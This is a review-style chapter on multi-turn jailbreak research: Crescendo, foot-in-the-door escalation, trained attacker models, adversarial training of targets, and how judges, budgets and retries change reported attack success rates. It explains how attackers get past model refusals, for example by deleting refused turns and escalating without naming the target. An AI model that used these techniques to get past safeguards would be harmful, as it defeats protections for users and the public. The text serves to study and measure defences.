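In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained attacker models to hold conversations of up to five turns. One reward scores each reply separately, and a second scores the attacker's messages as a series, including how well they progress from turn to turn. The second reward may restore some of the credit that preparatory turns lose when replies are scored separately. A language model provides the rewards during training, but a different classifier judges the final results, so the attacker cannot succeed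 merely by exploiting the errors of the model that rewarded it.

Against GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025, their best attacker succeeded on about 90 percent of harmful requests. Training accounts for only part of this. With the same instructions but no training, the attacking model succeeded on about 23 percent of requests from one standard set with a single message, and on 59 percent with five turns. Training raised these figures to 79 and 90 percent. Extra turns may help partly because the attacker has five replies in which to succeed instead of one.

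Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their attacker, which reads the target's replies, with SEMA, which writes all its messages in advance. SEMA did better by 2.5 percentage points on requests like those in its training, and worse by 6.5 points on a different set. Reading the replies therefore seems to help with unfamiliar requests, but messages written in advance were nearly as effective against this target.

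The trained attacker also succeeded on 82 to 93 percent of requests against three models that were not used in its training. All three were small open models, weaker than the one it had trained on. An outsider who wants to avoid detection would need to train on an open model and then attack a stronger commercial one, and these results do not measure how well that works.

### Training the target model against its attacker

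A developer can use a trained attacker to improve the target. Perez and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that developers have no query limits on their own models and can fix faults before release. They suggested training the attacker and target together. Each would then train against the other's latest version, whereas a fixed list of attacks soon goes out of date.

Bullwinkel and colleagues alternate between training the attacker and training the target, holding the other fixed for several steps at a time. They reward the target for refusing to help the attacker. This reward alone would teach the target to refuse everything, so they also mix in harmless requests and reward helpful answers to them. They train the attacker alone first, because when both start untrained, the attacker almost always fails and the target has few mistakes to learn from.

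In *self-play*, a single model takes both sides. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their system with others, including Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. Self-RedTeam uses the same weights for attacker and target and switches between the roles, and each side's gain is the other's loss. AdvGame trains two separate models. All the systems compared started from the same small open model. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded in three standard tests, and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model still answered.

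| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam (self-play) | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame (two models) | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 81.2 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, smaller attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 95.6 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, larger attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 93.6 |

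AdvGame produced the most resistant model, but it also refused nearly one in five of the harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues' models answered almost all of these requests, but more attacks succeeded against them. On another set of harmless prompts, AdvGame's model answered more (94.4 percent) than the model trained against the larger attacker (88.8 percent). Training against the larger attacker produced a more resistant model in every test, though the margin was small in some.

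The jailbreaks in the DAN column differ in style from the attacker's, and about a quarter of them still worked after training. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their attacker had settled on a narrow set of approaches, so the target was never trained against others. Two methods for keeping the attacker's word choices random did not solve the problem.

The targets in these rows from Bullwinkel and colleagues were trained and tested only against single messages, even though the same researchers had built an attacker for conversations. The results are good evidence that training against an adaptive attacker makes a model harder to break with one message, but they do not measure resistance to escalation. *Not All Turns Matter* describes MTSA, a system that alternates between training a multi-turn attacker and training its target, using rewards that account for later turns.

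## Escalation over several turns

An escalating attacker starts with harmless requests and moves towards the target output. Each message builds on the conversation so far, especially the model's own replies.

Escalation can be confused with persistence, in which the attacker rewords a refused request and sends it again without adding anything to make it more acceptable. An invented dialogue pasted into one long message may also look like escalation, but the target model replies only once and the attacker writes all the earlier replies. An attacker who splits a task over separate sessions does not need to escalate in any of them. Experiments can compare escalation with persistence to measure the effect of the build-up, and with a pasted dialogue to measure the effect of spreading the build-up over real turns.

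### Crescendo

The best-known escalation attack is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, tested on the main chatbots of the time. The attacker starts with a general question about the subject, asks for more about something in the reply, and continues in small steps until the model writes what it would have refused to write at the start. The attacker's messages mostly refer back to what the model has just written and avoid naming the target output, so a filter on incoming messages has little to detect.

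If the model refuses, the attacker edits the last message and sends it again, which removes the refusal from the history. ChatGPT and Gemini allowed this. On services without an edit function, the researchers started a new session.

They first carried out the attack by hand, trying ten tasks on seven models with at most four attempts at each task. Only one of the 70 combinations failed outright. In two others, the attack got past the training of Gemini's model but was caught by a separate filter on its output. The researchers confirmed that the model had complied by running the same tasks through an interface without the filter.

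An automated version of the attack uses one language model to write each message based on the replies so far, another to judge whether the task is complete, and a further check for mistakes in the judge's reasoning. When the target refuses, the program deletes the refused message from the target's history but keeps a record of it for the attacking model, which can try something else.

### The foot in the door

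*Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names its attack after an effect from social psychology. In a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, people who had first displayed a small sign supporting safe driving were much more willing to put up a far larger, more obtrusive one. An earlier jailbreak paper, *Foot In The Door* (2024), used the same name and drew on the same experiment.

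In Weng and colleagues' attack, a helper model writes 12 requests of increasing severity, from a harmless one to the target. A program sends them to the chatbot in order. After a refusal, it removes the refused request from the history and examines the chatbot's last reply before the refusal. If that reply was more cautious than the request called for, the program asks the chatbot to revise it. Otherwise, the helper model writes a new request of intermediate severity.

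The attack targeted GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five small open models. With three attempts per harmful request, it succeeded on an average of 94 percent of 100 requests across the seven models, and on 91 percent of a separate set of 80. It used about 16 queries per request, far fewer than the thousands that the reinforcement-learning attack of 2020 could use on one word.

The comparison with human behaviour may be misleading. Freedman and Fraser's participants had themselves agreed to the small request. Weng and colleagues also took conversations that had worked on one model and gave them to other models, presenting the first model's replies as the new model's own. Conversations from Llama 3.1 succeeded on 70 percent of requests with GPT-4o mini and 76 percent with a Mistral model. A suitable history therefore seems to be enough, whether or not the target model wrote it.

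### Four ways to organise an attack

Li and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and found 45 methods for attacking over several turns or sessions. They excluded single prompts that contain a fabricated dialogue. They sort the methods into four categories, and a method can belong to more than one. The last column gives the number of methods they list in each category.

| Category | What the attacker does | Methods |
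|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | Uses earlier turns to make a later request seem acceptable | 40 |
| Strategy refinement | Follows an explicit plan, often revising it after each reply | 32 |
| Trajectory branching | Explores several related conversations and uses the results of one to guide another | 8 |
| Session splitting | Divides the task among isolated sessions and combines the answers | 3 |

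Crescendo counts as both dialogue escalation and strategy refinement, because the attacker prepares the context and adapts the approach to the model's replies. The foot-in-the-door attack counts only as dialogue escalation. The category determines how much of an attack a defender can see in one session.

Most methods combine escalation with other techniques, so a high success rate does not prove that escalation caused it. Li and colleagues make a similar point about conversation length, which is hard to separate from preparation because the methods that build up to the final request most carefully also produce the longest conversations.

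### Three possible explanations

Escalation may succeed because a long context weakens the model's safeguards, whatever the context contains. Another possibility is that the order of the turns matters, so that a gradual rise in severity works where the same messages in a different order would fail. More turns may also just give the attacker more tries. Zhang and colleagues warn that one method may beat another because it has a larger search budget. All three explanations could be partly true.

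*M2S* (2025) cites success rates above 70 percent for people attacking over several turns, compared with single-digit rates for automated single-turn attacks on strong defences. This common comparison varies both the type of attacker and the number of turns, so it does little to separate their effects.

### What the context contributes

Russinovich and colleagues tested how each turn in a short Crescendo conversation affected whether Llama 2 70B would write a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asked about the general subject, the second narrowed it to the word, and the third asked for the paragraph without naming the word. The estimated chance of compliance was 99.9 percent with all three messages and 17.3 percent without the first.

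When the final message named the word, the chance of compliance fell below 1 percent, even with both preparatory turns still in place. The longer context therefore helped the attacker only when the final message left the objectionable part unsaid. These results come from one conversation with one model, and the researchers estimated compliance from the first word of the reply, but the differences are very large.

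In a related test, Russinovich and colleagues added the model's preceding reply to the context one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance generally rose with each sentence, but one noting that the word was controversial lowered it. The chance still reached 100 percent when they removed the most influential sentence, so no single sentence was responsible.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined how context affects a model's internal state. They used two versions of Llama 3 8B, one with extra training against single-turn jailbreaks. For each version, they trained a small classifier to tell from the model's internal state whether a reply was harmful. The classifiers were more than 99 percent accurate on single-turn examples.

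The researchers then took five successful Crescendo conversations, kept the final harmful reply fixed, and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received. The classifiers labelled less of the reply as harmful when the input included more turns. The drop was usually sharpest when the researchers added just one earlier turn.

The attack generally still worked, with nearly the same result, when they pasted the whole preceding conversation into a single user message. Together with the transferred conversations in Weng and colleagues' experiment, this is fairly good evidence that the text in the history matters more than taking turns. However, an attacker normally has to go through the turns to get that text, because the model writes half of it.

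The experiment did not compare the history with unrelated text of the same length, so it cannot separate the effect of length from that of content. The classifiers were also trained only on single-turn examples, so they may simply be less reliable on conversations. Many-shot jailbreaking does not separate the two effects either, because the text it adds is harmful.

### Rising, repeated and shuffled severity

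Li and colleagues tested the order of the turns more directly. They took questions from a set with severity labels and put several to the model before a final harmful question. In one condition, the severity rose from turn to turn. In another, the attacker reused mild questions throughout, which kept the conversation the same length without escalation. In the third, the questions covered the available severity levels in shuffled order. The test used 50 final questions and seven target models.

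Averaged over the seven models, the attack succeeded on 89 percent of the final questions when severity rose over the conversation, 77 percent when mild questions were repeated and 60 percent when severity was shuffled. The order of the turns therefore appears to matter. Harmless context also appears to matter, since mild questions alone were enough in most cases.

Li and colleagues write that rising severity gave the strongest results on all seven models, but their figures show ties on three. Repeated mild questions matched rising severity on two versions of Vicuna, at 96 and 100 percent, and the shuffled order matched it on Mistral, at 100 percent. The tied conditions also have the same average harmfulness score to two decimal places, which is unlikely in separate runs, so some entries may be copying errors.

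Several of the other differences are small. On three models, rising severity beat the better alternative by only two to four of the 50 questions, or four to eight percentage points. The difference was clearest on Llama 3, where rising severity scored 82 percent and the alternatives scored 46 and 48 percent. All seven targets are small open models from 2024 or earlier, and some had little safety training. The experiment is therefore moderate evidence that order mattered on some older models, and weak evidence about current assistants.

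The shuffled order may have failed partly because it put a severe question near the beginning. If the model refused that question and the refusal stayed in the history, it would be more likely to refuse later questions. In that case, gradual escalation works by avoiding early refusals, and the rise in severity itself may contribute little.

### More turns as more tries

An attack that succeeds with probability p on each independent try has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of succeeding at least once in k tries, so a 5 percent chance per try becomes 40 percent in ten tries. A ten-turn conversation could therefore succeed more often than a single message even if the early turns had no effect on the later ones.

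The formula overestimates the attacker's success when some requests are harder than others. If half of the requests succeed 10 percent of the time and the other half never succeed, the average is still 5 percent per try, but after ten tries the attacker has succeeded on only 33 percent of the requests.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, measured the effect of repetition alone. They ran each conversation up to ten times against the same model, with the same scripted user messages, and counted how many conversations succeeded at least once. For one older collection of scripts, success on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 7 percent with one try to 34 percent with ten, compared with the 52 percent expected if the tries were independent. On GPT-4.1 mini it rose from 6 to 22 percent, compared with an expected 47 percent.

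On GPT-4, the automated version of Crescendo succeeded more often per run than a many-shot attack, which uses one very long message, but less often for about the same number of queries. Crescendo succeeded in 56 percent of runs on average, and at least once in ten runs for 98 percent of the 50 requests tested. The many-shot attack succeeded in 37 percent of runs, and at least once in ten for 86 percent of requests. However, a Crescendo run could take up to ten rounds, while a many-shot run took one message. With about ten queries each, the many-shot attack therefore reached 86 percent and Crescendo 56 percent. Crescendo's messages are much shorter and less conspicuous, though.

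Li and colleagues compared escalation with persistence on 100 harmful requests. The attacker either asked directly, repeated the request up to ten times with new wording after each refusal, or used the foot-in-the-door method for up to ten turns. The last column of the table is calculated from the formula, not measured in their experiment. It gives the success rate that ten independent direct requests would have if every request were equally difficult.

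| Target model | Direct request | Persistence | Escalation | Ten independent tries (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Persistence was barely better than a direct request on any of the models. This is good evidence that extra turns alone are not enough, and that an attacker gains a great deal by changing what the turns contain.

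The comparison still does not rule out that escalation works because it gets more tries. Repeated requests in one conversation are not independent, because each refusal can make the next one more likely. The foot-in-the-door program removes refusals from the history, so it may benefit partly from the clean transcript. On three of the four models, escalation succeeded about as often as the formula predicts for ten independent direct requests. That may be a coincidence, and real repeated requests would probably succeed less often than the formula predicts. A fairer test would have sent each direct request in ten new sessions.

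GPT-4o judged the replies in both of Li and colleagues' comparisons, and a score of at least 4 out of 5 counted as a success. It was also one of the four targets in the comparison with persistence, so it graded its own replies. Judging errors probably don't explain the large gap between persistence and escalation, because every condition had the same judge, but the exact percentages are less reliable. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) lists the judge and the number of attempts among the conditions that jailbreak success depends on.

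Another of Li and colleagues' experiments kept the number of turns and retries fixed and varied how the attacker planned. Against GPT-4o, an attacker with a single fixed plan succeeded on 54 percent of requests. Success rose to 64 percent when the attacker chose among several plans by their earlier scores, and to 82 percent when a language model chose a plan after reading the conversation. Against the more recent Gemini 3.1 Flash, the rates were lower but rose in the same order, at 27, 34 and 47 percent. Extra turns cannot explain these increases, because all the attackers had the same number. Having several plans may explain some of the first increase but not the second, because both of the stronger attackers had several.

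### Whether longer conversations work better

MultiBreak is a collection of 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six user messages each, covering 2,665 harmful aims. Song and colleagues found that these conversations succeeded more often than single messages written for the same aims, and that the gap grew with the number of turns. For the types of harm on which single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

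Taken at face value, this result fits all three explanations, because longer conversations contain more context, more room for gradual steps and more tries. The comparison is also unfair, because a different program wrote the single messages. The researchers had selected the conversations for their success against a set of test models, and had trained the programs that wrote the conversations on earlier successes.

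A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids some of these problems. Song and colleagues took 50 harmful requests from outside their collection and had their trained programs turn them into conversations. The table compares the original requests with these conversations, using one try for each.

| Target model | One turn | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
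| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Conversations succeeded more often than the original requests on all three models, but going beyond six turns made little difference, and success on Llama fell. These results best fit the view that a few preparatory turns help and additional ones add little. Success should have kept rising if length alone weakened the safeguards, or if each turn were an equally good new attempt. However, the longer conversations also strayed a little further from the original request, which may have lowered their success rate, and with only 50 requests, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

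### How much of the conversation an attack needs

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) asked how many turns an attacker could leave out of a successful attack. They took the attacker's messages from a successful conversation, removed the earliest ones, and sent the rest unchanged in a new session, where the target model wrote new replies. The *effective horizon* is the smallest number of final messages that still reaches the original score, within a small tolerance. Dividing it by the original number of messages gives a ratio, which is 1 if the attack needs the whole conversation.

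Two automated attacks, one on Llama 3.3 70B and one on Llama 3.1 8B, used conversations of up to five turns. In successful two-turn conversations, the ratio of messages needed to messages sent averaged 0.73 and 0.68. Since a two-turn conversation can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, the final message alone was enough more than half the time. For longer conversations the average was usually between 0.5 and 0.6. In a larger test on Llama 3.3 70B, 111 successful five-turn conversations had an average ratio of 0.51, so about two or three of the five messages were enough.

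In one example, the judge scored the five replies 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, where 5 counted as success. The final message alone, sent in a new session, got a reply that scored 4. The last two messages together got a reply that scored 5, so the first three were no longer needed.

These results suggest that escalation does not depend on a long context or require a full progression from a harmless start. A shorter build-up may still help, because the final message was often not enough by itself. When Weng and colleagues removed parts of their 12-step conversations, they similarly found that the later requests contributed more than the early ones. Jumping from early requests straight to the most severe one worked much less well than keeping a gradual sequence near the end.

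The effective horizon may underestimate how much history an attack needs. Wei and colleagues look for the shortest sequence that works, but the target model's replies vary between runs, so every shorter sequence they test is another chance to succeed by luck. Repeated trials of each sequence would give a better estimate. The ratio also depends on the judge's scores, which GPT-4o provided for one of the two attacks.

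The study gives some support to the explanation based on tries, because an attacker may spend many of the turns looking for messages that work. But Wei and colleagues point out that the early turns may have been needed to find the later ones. In the five-turn example, the attacker could have learned from the first three replies which framing the model would accept. An attacker who already has the last two messages can skip those turns, but one starting on a new target output may still need them.

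## Measuring attack success in one turn and in many

In the experiments on escalation, the foot-in-the-door attack succeeded on 94 percent of requests and the automated version of Crescendo succeeded in 56 percent of runs. The researchers used different target models, numbers of attempts and judges, so these figures don't show which attack is better. Changing a single condition of an experiment can move the success rate by tens of percentage points.

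### What goes into the rate

Suppose that an attacker pursues N harmful requests and may collect up to B replies for each. Let J be 1 if the judge accepts a reply as a success and 0 if not. The attack success rate is then

ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ J(rᵢₖ, xᵢ)

where xᵢ is request i and rᵢₖ is the k-th reply that the attacker gets while pursuing it, with k running from 1 to B. Because of the maximum, a request counts as a success whether the judge accepts one reply or all of them. Collecting more replies can therefore raise the rate but never lower it.

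Some experimenters instead report the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests and succeeds 60 times in all, which is 6 percent of attempts. The share of requests on which the attacker succeeded at least once is also 6 percent if all the successes came from six requests, but 60 percent if they came from 60 different requests.

Taking the maximum also magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts 2 percent of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, the judge will accept at least one of ten such replies 18 percent of the time and at least one of fifty 64 percent of the time.

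In their survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban avoided comparing numbers across papers when differences in method changed what the numbers measured. They also gave a high success rate no extra weight when the number of attempts or the judge was unclear. Attacks over several turns have more conditions to report than single messages do, and a reader needs to know these conditions to interpret a success rate.

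| Condition | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Requests | Which harmful requests, and how the experimenters chose them |
| Target model | The exact version, its settings, its system prompt and any active filters |
| Attacker | Who or what wrote the messages, and whether it read the replies |
| Turn limit | The longest conversation allowed |
| Retries | How often the attacker could replace a failed message, and whether refusals stayed in the history |
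| Restarts | How many new conversations the attacker could begin for the same request |
| Judge | Its instructions, its threshold, and whether it read one reply or the whole conversation |
| Stopping rule | What ended an attack, and whose verdict counted |
| Unit | Whether the rate is per request, per conversation or per attempt |

### Five attacks with the same budget

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to compare attacks while holding these conditions fixed. They tested five attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Two of the attacks were Crescendo and foot-in-the-door. A third, Chain of Attack, plans a series of messages that move closer in meaning to the request. ActorBreaker approaches the request through people or things connected with it, and X-Teaming uses several language models to devise personas and turn-by-turn plans. Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model,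 wrote the messages for all five attacks. The targets were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two versions of Llama 3.

The researchers limited each conversation to five turns and compared two budgets for the total number of messages sent to the target, including retries and restarts. The larger budget allowed 50 messages and followed each attack's original design, so X-Teaming could try ten plans and ActorBreaker could start from five different actors. The smaller budget allowed ten messages, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

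The smaller budget reduced Chain of Attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 81.1 to 45.9 percent. On average across the four target models, ActorBreaker's success rate fell by 29 percentage points, X-Teaming's by 23 and Chain of Attack's by 20, while foot-in-the-door's fell by only 4 and Crescendo's rose by about 1. Success rates fell most for the attacks designed to restart or go back repeatedly.

On GPT-4o, Crescendo succeeded on 79.3 percent of requests with the smaller budget and 74.2 percent with the larger one. The difference is probably chance, since a rate near 75 percent on 159 requests has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Extra tries may still help Crescendo, even though its success rate was stable across budgets. Zhang and colleagues' version retries only after a refusal and never starts again, so it probably left much of the larger budget unused. When Russinovich and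 colleagues ran the full attack ten times on each request, it succeeded at least once on a far larger share of requests than it did in an average run.

### Three judges and the same replies

Each attack came with its own judge. In MT-JailBench all the judges are GPT-4o, but with different instructions.

- Chain of Attack's judge answers 0 or 1. Its instructions reserve 1 for replies that fully answer the request, but one of the examples gives a 1 to a reply that opens with a refusal and then offers something on the subject.
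- The foot-in-the-door judge answers "safe" or "unsafe". It requires harmful content with specific details, and a warning in the reply makes no difference.
- The other three attacks use a score from 1, for a refusal, to 5, for full compliance. Replies that discuss the subject without giving the attacker what they asked for fall in between.

Zhang and colleagues then counted an attack as successful only if all three judges accepted the reply. On GPT-4o, foot-in-the-door's success rate fell from 86.8 percent, as scored by its own judge, to 17.6 percent. Chain of Attack's fell from 92.5 to 49.1 percent, and X-Teaming's from 87.9 to 72.6 percent.

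The two yes-or-no judges gave similar success rates for most attacks, but the rate for foot-in-the-door was less than half as high with Chain of Attack's judge as with foot-in-the-door's own. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge designed for one attack may fit that attack too closely and inflate its success rate.

The stopping rule may explain part of the fall. If an attack ends as soon as its own judge accepts a reply, a lenient judge can end it before the attacker sends a message whose reply might have satisfied the stricter judges. The 17.6 percent may therefore underestimate what foot-in-the-door could achieve with a stricter judge guiding it. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, give a similar warning about rescoring their own saved attacks.

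Requiring all three judges to agree also means missing more real successes. If each judge independently missed 10 percent of them, a unanimous vote would miss 27 percent. The three judges here are the same model, so they probably share some errors, which requiring agreement cannot remove. GPT-4o also graded its own replies when it was the target.

### How the ranking changes

The table gives success rates in percent for two of the target models. "Own" means the attack's own judge judged success, "all" means all three judges had to agree, and 50 and 10 are the message budgets.

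| Target and attack | Own, 50 | Own, 10 | All, 50 | All, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o: X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o: Foot-in-the-door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4o: Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o: ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5: Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
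| GPT-5: Foot-in-the-door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5: X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5: ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5: Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

With the original budgets and judges, Chain of Attack ranks first on both models, while Crescendo ranks fourth on GPT-4o and last on GPT-5. With the small budget and all three judges, Crescendo ranks first on GPT-4o and second to X-Teaming on GPT-5, and foot-in-the-door drops to last on both. Crescendo and X-Teaming differ by only about 7 points on each model, which could be due to chance, but foot-in-the-door drops far too much for chance to explain.

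The effects of a smaller budget and stricter judging roughly multiply. For Chain of Attack on GPT-5, the smaller budget leaves 57 percent of the original success rate and the stricter judging leaves 26 percent. Applying both reductions to the original rate gives a predicted rate of about 12 percent, close to the measured 11.3 percent. All three judges confirmed about a quarter of this attack's successes at either budget, so the extra tries do not seem to have added mostly false successes.

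Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between attacks, and found that how an attack wrote its messages mattered more than its rules for revising them or for deciding when to retry. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the conversation so far, while the other three plan a series in advance and revise it when something goes wrong. This fits the view that an adaptive attacker has an advantage, although the two groups of attacks differ in other ways. The researchers caution that results for commercial models such as GPT-5 may include the effect of the provider's filters.

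### Fifteen closed models

Many published safety scores come from single-message tests. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares one-turn and multi-turn results for 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which says the findings are meant to inform one of its AI security products, Cisco AI Defense.

Each model received 2,006 single messages and about 470 multi-turn attacks. The researchers tested the models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product. These are the success rates, in percent, for eight of the 15 models.

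| Model | One turn | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |

A low one-turn success rate did not guarantee a low multi-turn rate. Nearly all of the single-message attacks on GPT-5.4 failed, but a quarter of the multi-turn attacks succeeded. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) reports multi-turn success rates of 26 to 93 percent for eight models with public weights, two to ten times their one-turn rates.

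All three of Amazon's Nova models had much lower attack success rates over several turns than in one. If the requests and methods were the same, extra turns could not make success less likely, because an attacker could open the conversation with any of the single messages. The two tests must therefore differ in difficulty for reasons other than length, so the gap between their success rates does not measure the effect of extra turns. Many of the single messages were already disguised jailbreaks, such as ones that rephrase a request or impersonate another AI system, while the multi-turn attacks used role-play, escalation and three other strategies.

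The published multi-turn success rate is per attack, and the 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, an average of nearly five per conversation. If the attacks in a conversation were independent, Claude Opus 4.5's 11 percent per attack would mean at least one success in about 43 percent of conversations. They are probably not independent, so the true figure is likely to be lower. For the same reason, Conley and Chang's margins of error for the multi-turn rates, which treat every attack as a separate trial, are probably too narrow.

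The choice of requests also strongly affects the success rate. Across all 15 models, attacks seeking content about murder succeeded 61 percent of the time, and attacks seeking bomb threats 4 percent. These categories had only 75 and 54 attacks, but the gap is wide enough that a different mix of requests would change the overall rate considerably. Cisco's team chose the prompts partly for their high success rates, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to ordinary use. Conley and Chang also took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them.

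Comparisons between models on the same test are more reliable. In the clearest one, turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast halved the success rate of the same multi-turn attacks, so a model's name alone is not enough to identify what an experiment tested. Success also depended much more on the model than on the attack strategy. Average success ranged only from 20 percent for escalation to 30 percent for role-play, but within each strategy the rates for the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 90 percentage points apart.

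Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* reports that 161 of 205 multi-turn attacks succeeded, or 78.5 percent, compared with 23.5 percent in Cisco's test of the same model. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, counts a group of related attempts as a success if any of them works. It also turned reasoning off and used different requests from Cisco's. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap, so the two figures are not evidence that the model changed or that either company made a mistake.

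### Fifteen rounds against a defender without memory

Jain and colleagues measured how attack success grows when an attacker can learn from failures. In each of their 21 scenarios, a model does a job, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to customers, and the attacker writes part of what it reads. A program checks the output for a specific violation, such as a leaked password, so the result does not depend on a language model's judgment. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds.

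In their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Jain and colleagues report attack success rates of 0 to 1 percent in the first round and 8.3 to 19.0 percent over 15 rounds, depending on the defender. The revised paper gives slightly lower 15-round rates of 7.9 percent for Opus, 9.5 for GPT-5.4 and 16.8 for Gemini. Across all defenders, the rate was 0.3 percent after one round, 5.1 after five, 9.0 after ten and 11.4 after 15. It was still rising at round 15, so the final figures depend on when the researchers stopped.

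The success rate in the first round is near zero partly because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios to favour ones in which attacks could succeed after several rounds. The gap between the first round and the fifteenth is therefore probably wider than it would be on tasks chosen without that aim.

This attack also differs from escalation. The defender starts each round in a new session with no record of earlier attempts, so the attacker cannot build up a helpful history. In a smaller experiment, attackers who could read their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that record had the same 15 tries but won none of 36. This is good evidence that the successes came from learning from the replies, not just from repetition.

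Another experiment used Opus as the attacker and gave some defenders a memory of the session. It used three scenarios and two versions of the attacker's instructions.

| Attacker's instructions | Defender without memory | Defender with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Written for separate sessions | 31 of 54 succeeded | 17 of 54 succeeded |
| Written for one continuing conversation | 2 of 54 succeeded | 8 of 54 succeeded |

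Memory helped the defender with the first set of instructions, perhaps by letting it recognise a returning attacker. With the second set, memory seems to have helped the attacker, who could then build on earlier turns, but the numbers are small. Results against defenders without memory may therefore overstate or understate how well a chatbot would resist attack in a long conversation.

The success rate also depends on which model writes the attacks. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 15 percent of the time when Opus wrote them and 7 percent when either of the other models did. Jain and colleagues point out that a safety-trained attacker may refuse to try some approaches that a person would be willing to try. The software around the target also affects the rate. In a competition using a single open model, success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the defensive programs that entrants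 had written for it.

Even when a program checks for exact text, someone has to decide which appearances of that text count as a successful attack. Jain and colleagues' main check ignores some appearances of forbidden text, such as those inside a refusal. By that check, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Opus than against GPT-5.4, though the difference was not statistically significant. A broader check, which counts forbidden text anywhere in the output, reverses the order, with success rates of 15.2 percent for Opus and 10.8 percent for GPT-5.4. In some of the extra cases, the model revealed nothing new because it repeated text the attacker had supplied.

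A successful attack may also be hard to repeat. When the researchers sent 62 successful sequences of messages to the same target three more times each, the sequences worked in 67 percent of trials. They worked in 12 percent of trials against the other two models.

### Developers' tests of late 2026

The models in these studies date from 2024 to early 2026. For newer models, much of the evidence comes from their developers, who have an interest in good results but can run tests that outsiders cannot.

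OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, without production filters against attackers that adapt over several turns. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is a strict measure, because even a small chance of failure adds up over many attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than the company's earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in Astra's training.

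The same card also reports averages, which can look much more reassuring. Astra's rate of resisting instructions planted in documents rose to 99.79 percent per query. If that rate held for independent tries, an attacker with 400 of them would still have a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September 2026, shows how much a system prompt can change a one-turn rate. Given harmful requests in seven languages, the model gave harmful help 5.3 percent of the time on its own and 0.5 percent of the time with the Claude.ai system prompt. Neither test included Anthropic's real-time filters. In other tests, a simulated user gradually steered the conversation towards harm. Anthropic describes the results of these tests as generally in line with those of its earlier Mythos 5 model, and found that the system prompt helped here too.

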